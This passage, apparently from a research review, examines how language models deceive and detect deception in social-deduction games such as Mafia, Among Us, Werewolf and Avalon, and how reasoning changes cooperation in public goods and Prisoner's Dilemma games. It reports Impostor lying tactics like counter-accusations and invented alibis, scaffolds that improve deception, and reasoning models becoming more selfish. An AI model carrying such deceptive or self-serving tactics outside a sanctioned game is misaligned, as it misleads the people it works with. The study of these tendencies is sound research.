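Costa and Vicente used 14,000 games to estimate the three numbers for ten models. The equation's squared error on combinations of models left out of the fitting was 77% lower than the error from always predicting a 50% win rate. Predicting the average win rate would have been a fairer baseline, since always predicting 50% is easy to beat.

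The rankings differ a lot by role. As villagers, xAI's Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst, because in 69.9% of its games as detective it never revealed its role.

More reasoning alone doesn't explain these differences. Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model, beat Claude Opus 4.1, which Costa and Vicente also describe as an advanced reasoning model. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective and then voted to arrest her. GPT-4's moves in GTBench also often contradicted its plans.

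### What the lies consist of

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* examines how agents worded their deception in 1,100 games of Among Us, with four to eight players per game, all using Llama 3.2. The study sorts deceptive speech into falsification (stating something false), concealment (holding something back), and equivocation (being vague enough to deny it later). Most of the deception was equivocation, and falsification was rare. Agents deceived more under social pressure, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning.

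The number and length of discussions also had little effect on who won. Crewmates won more often when they ejected more players, but the rules partly guarantee this, since ejecting every Impostor wins the game. All the agents wrote out a "thinking process" before each action, so the study does not show what they would have said without reasoning.

Ahn and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on falsehoods. A language model labelled the Impostors' deceptive acts in their 192 games, classing 4,124 of the 4,492 verbal ones (92%) as falsification and only 62 as equivocation. Their models were newer (GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B), but differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. The largest group of falsifications, at 1,610, was counter-accusations, in which an Impostor under suspicion blames someone else. The mafiosi in Mini-Mafia did this almost every time the detective accused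 them.

The fabrications had little correlation with Impostor wins, at −0.02 for inventing an alibi and 0.16 for counter-accusations. Killing only when there were no witnesses had the highest correlation, at 0.43, but this is partly because, under the rules, Impostors normally win by killing Crewmates.

### When looking suspicious is enough

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that models can detect deception well without thinking about anyone's motives. In ordinary Werewolf, the player who looks most suspicious is usually a Werewolf, so the Villagers can win by voting out whoever hesitates or contradicts themselves. Mittal added a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only by being voted out. A suspicious player may now be a Werewolf or the Jester trying to look like one.

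GPT-4.1 played every role. The Villagers won all 11 games without the Jester, but 35% of games with the Jester. Mittal concludes that GPT-4.1 had been relying on suspicious cues rather than reasoning about the other players' goals. However, a Jester makes the game harder for anyone, and the experiment has no human baseline to show how often good reasoners would lose.

The Werewolves' votes are also hard to interpret. In 60–70% of games, GPT-4.1's Werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day, which lost them the game immediately. Each Werewolf knows its partner, so it can tell that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent. Voting out an innocent helps the Werewolves, so voting for that player is a gamble and doesn't necessarily show that the Werewolf misunderstood the Jester's goal.

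Mittal also gave the Jester a Reflexion-style record of lessons from earlier games. Over ten games per condition, this raised the Jester's win rate from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40% to 60% for Llama-3.3-70B. Mittal writes that the lessons hurt GPT-4.1, but in a larger rerun with shuffled roles, GPT-4.1's Jester won 63% of 32 games without lessons and 93% of 30 games with them. The Villagers' win rate fell by almost as much as the Jester's rose. The Villagers had no lessons, so it is unclear whether reflection helps deceivers more than it helps detectors.

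In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid win rates because a poor player can win with strong teammates. They took decisive moments from over 100 hours of televised Werewolf and asked models what the game's best player did next. About half the models scored below 0.50, but guessing would score only about 0.11 on the paper's example question, which has nine options. Some of the options counted as wrong may also have worked just as well as the best player's choice.

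### Two-pass reasoning in Avalon

Avalon tests how well players detect deception through votes and quests as well as talk. In a six-player version without special roles, four players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. A leader proposes a party for a quest, and everyone votes on it. If the party is approved, its members secretly vote for the quest to succeed or fail, and a single fail vote sabotages it. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures.

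*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) introduces recursive contemplation, or ReCon, a scaffold that makes the model reason in two passes. In the version implemented in *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model first works out which side each player is on. It then considers what the other players want it to believe and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. In one example from the original paper, a player whose only quest failed blames the failure on an Evil teammate. The model using ReCon notices that this player has never been on a successful quest and concludes that he is probably Evil himself.

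*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) compared ReCon with two reasoning models and with the paper's own agent, GRAIL. ReCon and GRAIL both used GPT-4.1. Each pairing played 20 games, and the table shows how often the Good team won. GRAIL plays only on the Good side.

| Good team | Random Evil team | ReCon | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Games won out of 80 |
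|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 57 |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 34 |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 30 |

The columns show how well the agents deceive. ReCon was the most successful Evil team, winning 75% of its games against these four opponents, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for o4-mini. As a Good team, however, ReCon won far fewer games than DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models were better at deceiving than at detecting in Among Us, but in Avalon the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was better at detecting. ReCon, which uses a two-pass prompt with a model that has no built-in reasoning, was better at deceiving.

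The comparison doesn't show that ReCon's two passes caused its success as a deceiver, because GPT-4.1 might deceive well without them. Rahimirad and colleagues also caution that the Evil and Good agents had different prompts. GameBench's two hidden-role games add little evidence, since RAP's high ratings in them come from very few matches.

### Updating a suspicion

GRAIL uses a probability model for most of the detection. Rahimirad and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a puzzle in which two of five players are Evil and two quests fail, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each team must include one Evil player, so Eve cannot be Evil. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong.

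Now suppose that GRAIL is a sixth player, with Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve. Two of the five are Evil, so each starts with a 40% chance. Dave votes for a party of Alice and Bob. Suppose that Evil players approve such a party 80% of the time and Good players 50% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{Dave is Evil} \mid \text{vote}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.32}{0.62} \approx 52\%$$

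Because exactly two of the five are Evil, a higher suspicion of Dave lowers the suspicion of everyone else, from 40% to 37% each.

Then the quest fails, so Alice, Bob or both must be Evil. This leaves seven of the ten possible Evil pairs. If two Evil members are no more likely to sabotage a quest than one, Alice and Bob rise to 56% each, and Carol and Eve fall to 24%. Dave drops back to 39%, because at least one of the two Evil players was in the party. An agent that tracked each player separately would have left him at 52%.

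GRAIL's numbers would be somewhat different. It replaces the invented 80% and 50% with estimates from a neural network trained on more than 100,000 games from Avalon websites. It also uses max-product belief propagation, a shortcut that compares only the most likely set of roles in which Dave is Evil with the most likely set in which he is Good. After the vote, those sets have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, which would give Dave a 62% chance of being Evil.

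The language model reads the discussion and judges whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. A judgment of "higher" changes that player's prior probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + β, where β starts near zero and grows as the game goes on. With β at 0.2, this would raise Dave's 52% in the worked example to 71%. The model also writes GRAIL's messages, but fixed rules determine its votes. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

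### A small model with a probability graph

GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 differ by only three games out of 80 in the table, so they are effectively tied. GRAIL's advantage is efficiency, since it generated less than a tenth as many tokens as any other agent. It also worked with small language models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it outperformed reasoning agents that used the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

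The graph accounts for most of GRAIL's success. Using the smallest Llama, GRAIL won 75% of its games even when Rahimirad and colleagues left out the language model's judgements about the players. When they used only those judgements, performance fell sharply as the models got smaller. The full system did better than either part alone. GRAIL's results, like ToolPoker's, are therefore weak evidence of what the language model could work out by itself.

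A larger model is not always a better detector, either. When Llama models played without the graph, the 405-billion-parameter version won less often than the 70-billion one. In the transcripts, Good agents gave in when Evil players asked to join the party.

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL with people. Three copies of GRAIL joined one human on the Good side against two Evil humans. These teams won 10 of 15 games, while teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (*p* = 0.054). The result is promising for GRAIL, but o4-mini was the weaker of the two reasoning models in the earlier games. The stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, would have been a harder test, but it was too slow and unreliable to use with people.

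### Training a model to detect

Saad and colleagues trained a language model to detect deception. They built 250 synthetic Avalon games with five players, two of them Evil. Code generated nearly all the votes and quest results, and language models wrote nearly all the dialogue. One Good player, the investigator, writes an analysis at the end of each round. In it, the investigator considers how each player's behaviour would look if they were Good and if they were Evil, rates how suspicious they are, and names the suspects.

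GPT-5.4 wrote two such analyses per round, one with ReCon and one with ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and looking up evidence. A judge model chose the better of the two, picking ReCon's in 64% of pairs even though both methods scored almost equally on its checklist. In 93% of games, the chosen analyses named both Evil players by the end. That figure overstates how well GPT-5.4 detects deception, because the judge had access to the true roles and used them to break ties.

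Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25:

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two Evil players, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt as the trained version | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, another prompt | 6 |

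The prompt alone doubled the untrained model's score. The frontier models also had no training on these synthetic games, so matching them doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is a better detector in general.

The improvement carried over only partly to 20 games between humans. The best trained version named all the Evil players and no one else in 7 games. The untrained model did so in 4 games with the same prompt and in 8 with the other prompt. The trained version's accusations did improve round by round. The F1 score, which penalises both false accusations and missed Evil players, rose from 0.43 to 0.58.

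Saad and colleagues also identify a flaw in the training. Each training prompt included the correct analyses from the previous two rounds, and copying the last accusation in them would solve 18 of the 25 test games. The model may have learned to rely on these analyses. In the tests, it saw its own earlier analyses instead, so a wrong accusation in an early round could carry through to the end.

### Is it the scaffold or the model?

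Most of these studies give every model the same scaffold of prompts, memory and planning. Ahn and colleagues object that the results may be due to the scaffold rather than the model. For their Minecraft game, they built a scaffold whose parts can be changed separately. They used models that can read images because the game is three-dimensional.

The information available to the agents mattered most. Impostors with only a first-person view killed nobody in ten games. After that, every agent also received a map and the other players' last known positions.

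Ahn and colleagues then varied four parts of the Impostors' scaffold:

| Part | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A plain record of recent steps | A separate model updates beliefs about each player |
| Planning | One step at a time | A long-term strategy guides each step |
| Reflection | None | Lessons after each meeting |
| Prompt | Rules and role only | Deception tactics with examples |

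None of the four made a statistically significant difference over 192 games. Long-term planning and reflection each raised the Impostors' win rate by about 9 percentage points (one-sided *p* = 0.096; a two-sided test would give about 0.19). Plain memory tended to do better than explicit beliefs about each player, although this could also be chance.

The Crewmates' scaffold had a larger effect, at least for one model. In half the games, the Crewmates tracked beliefs and planned one step at a time. In the other half, they used plain memory and a long-term strategy. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, switching to the second setup cut the Impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B on both sides, the rate rose from 44% to 52%, which may be due to chance. Because memory and planning changed together, it's unclear which one mattered. All of the GPT-4.1-mini Crewmates' wins in both setups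 came from completing tasks, so they didn't become better at catching liars.

In a second experiment, Ahn and colleagues compared 12 models using the same four combinations of scaffolds. Models that won more as Impostors also tended to win more as Crewmates. The correlation was 0.71, but with only 12 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gap between deceiving and detecting that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report, because a model that finds its way around and acts reliably has an advantage in both roles, whether or not it can spot a lie. Impostor win rates ranged from 36.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and one of the Gemma models to 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. This 34-point range is about as large as the 35-point drop for GPT-4.1-mini when only the Crewmates' scaffold changed.

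## Models trained to reason and the effect of longer thinking

Prompts and scaffolds leave the model's weights as they were, whereas a reasoning model gets its habit of long reasoning from training.

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes everything in the correct answers, including the reasoning, more likely and does the reverse for the wrong ones.

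Games make this harder, because the reward often comes only at the end and depends on the opponent and the cards. A sound bluff can fail because the opponent has a strong hand, and GRPO would then discourage the reasoning behind it.

Because these models reason even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, experiments vary their thinking budget instead. Providers define this budget in different ways, with no common scale. For example, *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.4 at "medium" effort, and Grok 4 with reasoning switched on.

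### The same deals with less and more thinking

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high budgets using card games that the models had almost certainly never seen. A program assembles each two-player game from randomly chosen parts, such as betting rounds, auctions and card swaps. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, puts in 3 of their 10 chips, and can bet in up to two rounds. Between the rounds, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. When hands are scored, a pair of Jacks adds 3 points and each King subtracts 3.

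Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 widely differing games from 2,000 usable ones. Twelve models played a total of 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones played in September. Each match is a single deal, and the same two models play it again with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck.

Each result is a margin, the chips one player gains minus the chips the other gains. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6. The models' overall ratings run from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. These models differ in size, age and training, so the ranking can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

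The thinking-budget test can, in principle, isolate the effect of longer thinking. Low-effort and high-effort versions of the same model played identical deals against the same opponent, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemma 4 31B. The table shows how much the margin per game rose with high effort.

| Model family | Gain | 95% interval | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
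| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |

The average gain over all 260 pairs is about 0.29, so the high-effort player won about a seventh of a chip more per game. For comparison, the overall ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 0.47.

Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant, and it is based on the fewest pairs, from just three games. Its interval looks precise because of how Shadarevian and colleagues calculated it. They repeatedly drew three games at random from the three tested, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. Any given game is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 samples, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. If the games had equal numbers of pairs, the interval therefore runs from the lowest average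 gain in any game to the highest. High effort did better in all three games, but that would happen one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely.

The four families together are slightly better evidence, because all four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Longer thinking probably helps a little in these games, but the test is too small to show how much or for which models. It also compares only two amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show how the models would play without any, or when more thinking stops helping.

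### Knowing the opponent and reasoning about the opponent

A model may gain more from information about its opponent than from extra time to think. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, either with or without the opposing program and a description of its strategy in the prompt.

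Seeing the strategy raised the margin by 0.72 per game on the same deals, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. This is larger than any of the four gains from longer thinking, although the opponents and games were different. The gain from seeing the strategy was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama, but only GPT-5.4's is significant on its own.

For five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the best and worst possible replies to each program. On a scale where the worst reply scores 0 and the best scores 1, the three models did as follows:

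| Model | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Claude produced a nearly perfect reply when given the opponent's strategy. Llama scored the same with and without that information, much as GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't use the prediction. For the stronger models, the hard part is finding out what the opponent does. Reading an opponent's complete program is much easier than inferring its habits from a few bets.

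Shadarevian and colleagues also looked at what the models reason about. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the visible reasoning for 9,778 moves and graded it from 0 to 3 on each of three topics: the player's own private information, planning ahead, and the opponent. For example, reasoning that ignored the opponent got 0 on the third topic, and reasoning about what the opponent expected the player to do got 3.

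In the one-third of games where a player's own cards matter most, each extra point for reasoning about private information was associated with 1.15 more chips of margin than in the other games. For planning ahead, the corresponding figure was 0.93 chips in the games where the best move depends most on how the rest of the deal unfolds. Reasoning about the opponent had almost no link with the margin, even in the games where the opponent's strategy matters most. Scores from three other judge models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern on a smaller sample.

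These links don't show that the reasoning caused the better results, because a model may write more about its cards when the cards happen to decide the game. The two positive links also depend on how the games are measured. With an earlier set of measures, they were smaller, at 0.69 and 0.40 chips, and not significant.

The lack of a link for opponents may be due more to the games than to the models. Shadarevian and colleagues simulated simple players and compared the best move against a particular opponent with the best move against the average one. Knowing the opponent raised the payoff by at most 0.05 standard deviations in any game. The models also had little evidence from which to learn an opponent's habits, because they played single deals with no memory of earlier ones, didn't know which model they faced, and couldn't talk to each other.

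A model can reason well about a game's rules and still misjudge its opponent, as happened in a three-card game where both players know who holds the Queen. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the Queen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 worked this out in their reasoning. But Llama called every bet when it held the Queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed. Astra's rating in this game was −0.95, although it ranks first overall.

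GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which worked because the players who bet almost always had the King. DeepSeek V3.1 called every time because it treated the King and the Jack as equally likely. The search in the earlier Kuhn poker example made the same mistake.

### Zero regret without mixing

Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models played against these strategies. The five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

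They also scored 66,306 tournament decisions from 24 of these games. A move's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best move, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions, and in at least 98.6% at every level of difficulty. For most other frontier models, the share of decisions with zero regret fell to between 87% and 95% in the hardest games.

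GPT-4's weak play in GTBench is a poor guide to how Astra plays. But zero regret is an easier standard to meet than equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, a player who always bluffs with a Jack and a player who never bluffs both have zero regret by this measure, because the two choices earn the same against an equilibrium opponent. An opponent who adjusts could exploit either player.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the models randomize their moves by giving each one the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium probabilities, and its results are statistically compatible with them. Reasoning at length therefore doesn't necessarily make a model choose at random when it should.

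However, an opponent who knew Astra's choices in these situations could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal if Astra's other moves followed the equilibrium. Against the weakest group of models, the gain would be about 0.13 chips. Predictability may do more harm in larger games, but there is little evidence on those. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and only 2 of the 16 games in the hardest third have decisions with a regret score.

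### From stated reads to changed play

Players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's habits. In Poker Arena, seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em at one table, in sessions of 20 hands. The models can keep notes between hands. The prompt also lists how often each opponent enters a pot and how aggressively they bet, and includes an instruction to use these figures to work out how each opponent plays.

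Singla and colleagues score opponent reading as the average of two scores. The first measures how much a model's mix of folds, calls and raises differs between opponents, from 0 for identical play to 1 for completely different play. The second comes from three judge models, which give full marks if the written reasoning names an opponent, describes a specific habit of that opponent and adjusts the model's strategy to it.

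Singla and colleagues report only this average, which can't show whether a model's reads change how it plays. A model that wrote perfect reads but played identically against everyone would score 0.50, higher than the best score in the study, Grok 4's 0.46. Even the part that measures differences in play isn't direct evidence of reading opponents. An action counts towards every opponent still in the hand, so a model that folds to large bets will seem to treat an aggressive player differently even if it doesn't know who is betting.

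In two of the hands that Singla and colleagues describe, a model states a read of its opponent and then makes a matching move. Claude Opus 4.6, holding an ace and a queen, cited its notes that Grok tended to fold to a second re-raise. It re-raised and Grok folded. In the other hand, Grok held nothing of value but bet twice against DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning that cautious players fold when someone keeps betting. DeepSeek called the first bet and folded to the second. The models might have made the same moves without these reads. A better test would give a model the same hand with different notes about its opponent and check whether it plays differently.

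Singla and colleagues tested three models with and without notes from earlier play, running ten sessions per condition. None of the differences was significant. The paper's text and table label the conditions in opposite ways, so it is unclear which models did better with notes.

In a third example, Singla and colleagues wrongly label a correct statement a hallucination. Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, with three more hearts on the table, and wrote that it had a queen-high flush, but they describe the hand as one heart short. They also count Kimi's mention of the ace and king of hearts as a hallucination because neither card was in its hand or on the table, although Kimi was considering what an opponent might hold. Counting such mentions this way lowers a model's factual-accuracy score for reasoning about specific hidden cards, which is an ordinary part of reading an opponent.

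Models that reasoned longer didn't consistently win more chips. Claude won by far the most, 15,730 chips. DeepSeek and Qwen3-max, the two models that ran without extended reasoning, finished third and sixth, while the thinking version of Kimi K2 came last and lost 12,558. Luck could account for the order of the models in the middle. The models also differ in much more than their reasoning, as they do in GENSTRAT's ranking.

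### Rewarding accurate predictions

Strat-Reasoner trains a model to predict its opponent and rewards it when the predictions are right. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. On each turn the model thinks freely, then fills in four fields:

1. What the opponent intended with their last move.
2. What the opponent expects the model to do now.
3. What the model intends to do.
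4. What the opponent will do next.

The opponent in training is also a language model that fills in the same template, so the training code can check the answers. It compares the first field with the opponent's written intention, the second with the opponent's written prediction, and the fourth with the opponent's next move. A judge model scores how well each pair matches, from 0 to 1, and the average of the three scores is the score for that turn.

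The model writes several responses for the same turn, and training favours those with above-average prediction scores. The result of the game also counts, since an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good move. The opponent's reasoning is available only in training, so the model has to infer it during actual play.

He and colleagues trained the model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. For each game, they then tested the model on a related, harder one. Each score in the table is an average over moving first and second and over opponents of different strengths. MARSHAL is another 4-billion-parameter model, trained by playing against itself without these prediction rewards.

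| Game | Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 67.6 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.4 | 74.5 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| MiniHanabi | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Connect Four (unseen) | 60.3 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 91.7 |
| Leduc Hold'em (unseen) | 58.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| SimpleHanabi (unseen) | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 72.8 |

The improvement over Qwen3-4B is clear in all six games. He and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.1%, which matches the mean relative increase across all their test scores. Calculated the same way, the increase is about 25% in the trained games and 19% in the unseen ones, so much of the improvement carries over to related games.

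Most of that transfer doesn't seem to need the prediction rewards, though, since MARSHAL improves almost as much in the unseen games and is only 0.6 points behind in Leduc. Strat-Reasoner's largest lead, in Kuhn poker, comes from matches against an equilibrium program. As with zero regret, a good score against such a program doesn't show that the model learned to bluff at the right rate.

In MiniHanabi, He and colleagues also trained a version that used the template but got no reward for its predictions. It did no better than the baseline, which suggests that filling in the template wasn't enough. Similarly, in *K-Level Reasoning*, asking GPT-4 for a prediction and a move in the same prompt did no better than CoT. However, MiniHanabi is a cooperative game whose players want to be understood, which makes them easier to predict than players who bluff.

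### Training on games to improve at mathematics

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, use games to try to teach a model reasoning that also helps it with other kinds of problem. They start from SPIRAL, an earlier method in which a model plays both sides of simple games and learns only from who wins. A model trained this way may learn that a King beats a Queen, which is useless outside the game, instead of learning to list the possible cases and calculate an expected value.

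Stratagem therefore has GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game. One grade, φ (phi), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract, clearly structured reasoning. The other, ψ (psi), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. The training signal is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \varphi A_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,\psi$$

where *A*<sub>game</sub> reflects how well the player did compared with its average result. Suppose that it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win with φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 gives 0.7, so training reinforces the reasoning, though less than it would under SPIRAL. The formula has an odd effect on losses. With ψ at 0, a loss with fully abstract reasoning gives −1, while a loss with entirely game-specific reasoning gives 0. The model learns nothing from the second loss, even if its game-specific reasoning was bad.

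Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of Qwen3-4B without the later training for reasoning and conversation, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They tested it on mathematics, general reasoning and programming instead, so the results don't show whether it plays better.

In mathematics, the score doubled from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, and rose from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each set has only 30 problems, so the model solved three more problems on each. On problems from another competition, the 2023 AMC, the base model scored 50%, SPIRAL 45% and Stratagem 60%. The evidence from programming is somewhat firmer because the HumanEval test has 164 problems, and the gain over the base model there was about 10 percentage points.

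Feng and colleagues also trained a version without ψ, which scored lower on eight of the nine tests. On the 2024 AIME it scored 6.7 points lower, a difference of two problems. Five people then rated the reasoning in 50 games and gave Stratagem the highest marks for abstraction and for developing its reasoning from step to step. GPT-4 rewarded the same qualities in training, so the ratings confirm that the training changed how the model writes its reasoning, but they don't show that the new reasoning wins more games.

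## Effects of reasoning on cooperation and honesty

In most of the games discussed so far, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a model that reasoned better should win more. In a social dilemma, where all players can gain or lose together, more reasoning can change what a model chooses without making it a better or worse player. The same can happen when a model has to choose between the truth and a profitable lie.

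### Why keeping the points always pays

In the public goods game that Li and Shirado used, each of the four players has 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so each contributor gets back only 50 points from their own contribution.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
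| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns 50 more in every row, so keeping them in a single round is rational for a model that cares only about its own score. But the group does worst when all four players keep their points, since each gets 100 instead of the 200 they would get if all four contributed.

### One decision with more reasoning

Li and Shirado ran 100 single-round trials per condition. Their prompt set no goal and described everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, as uncertain. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without chain-of-thought reasoning. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%. Adding more steps did not raise it again, and with 15 steps it was 33%.

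Reflection, in which a second prompt told GPT-4o to consider the outcomes and answer again, reduced cooperation by 57.7%. This must be a relative reduction, because with 100 trials per condition, a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. GPT-4o therefore still contributed in about 41% of trials.

These drops are too large to be explained by reasoning making the choice more random, which would move the rate towards 50% but not below it. One five-step chain offers a better explanation. GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and then made sure its choice served its self-interest, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. The reflection prompt is less neutral, since telling a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong. A control condition in which the model simply answered again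 would show how much this matters.

Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials and how much it gave away in the Dictator Game, where it divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's Dilemma | Points given away |
|---|---|---|---|
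| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

Cooperation fell in every cell, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without built-in reasoning, so not all language models give generous first answers. Switching on Claude's thinking hardly changed its cooperation in the two yes-or-no games, although its gifts in the Dictator Game shrank slightly more than those in the OpenAI row. Adding reasoning to a model therefore doesn't always make it much less cooperative, although it did for GPT-4o.

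The results on punishment are mixed. In one game, a player takes 30 points from another, and the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than V3, and Claude punished more often with thinking on.

Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes a model's first answer generous, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from zero-sum games such as poker. The claim about reasoning techniques is doubtful because Wei and colleagues developed chain-of-thought prompting on tasks such as school arithmetic. A simpler possibility is that writing out the payoffs makes a model more likely to identify keeping the points as the option that earns more.

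### When reasoning models join a group

The public goods game can also run for many rounds, which gives players a reason to cooperate now so that others will cooperate later. Li and Shirado had groups of four models, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds without telling them how many rounds there would be.

Groups of only GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 players earned 740. These totals appear to be the group's combined gain over the points it was given. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group, and four players have 40 chances to contribute over ten rounds, so the maximum gain is 4,000. If so, GPT-4o contributed 98% of the time and o1 about 19%.

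In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. A reasoning model can thus make a model without built-in reasoning less cooperative by being a selfish partner.

### Repeated play with rewards and punishments

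People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models do the same. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, each with three steps:

1. Each agent joins either a group that allows rewards and punishments or one that doesn't.
2. Each agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies each group's pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among that group's members.
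3. Each agent gets another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, agents can spend these on one another. One token buys either a reward of 1 token or a fine of 3.

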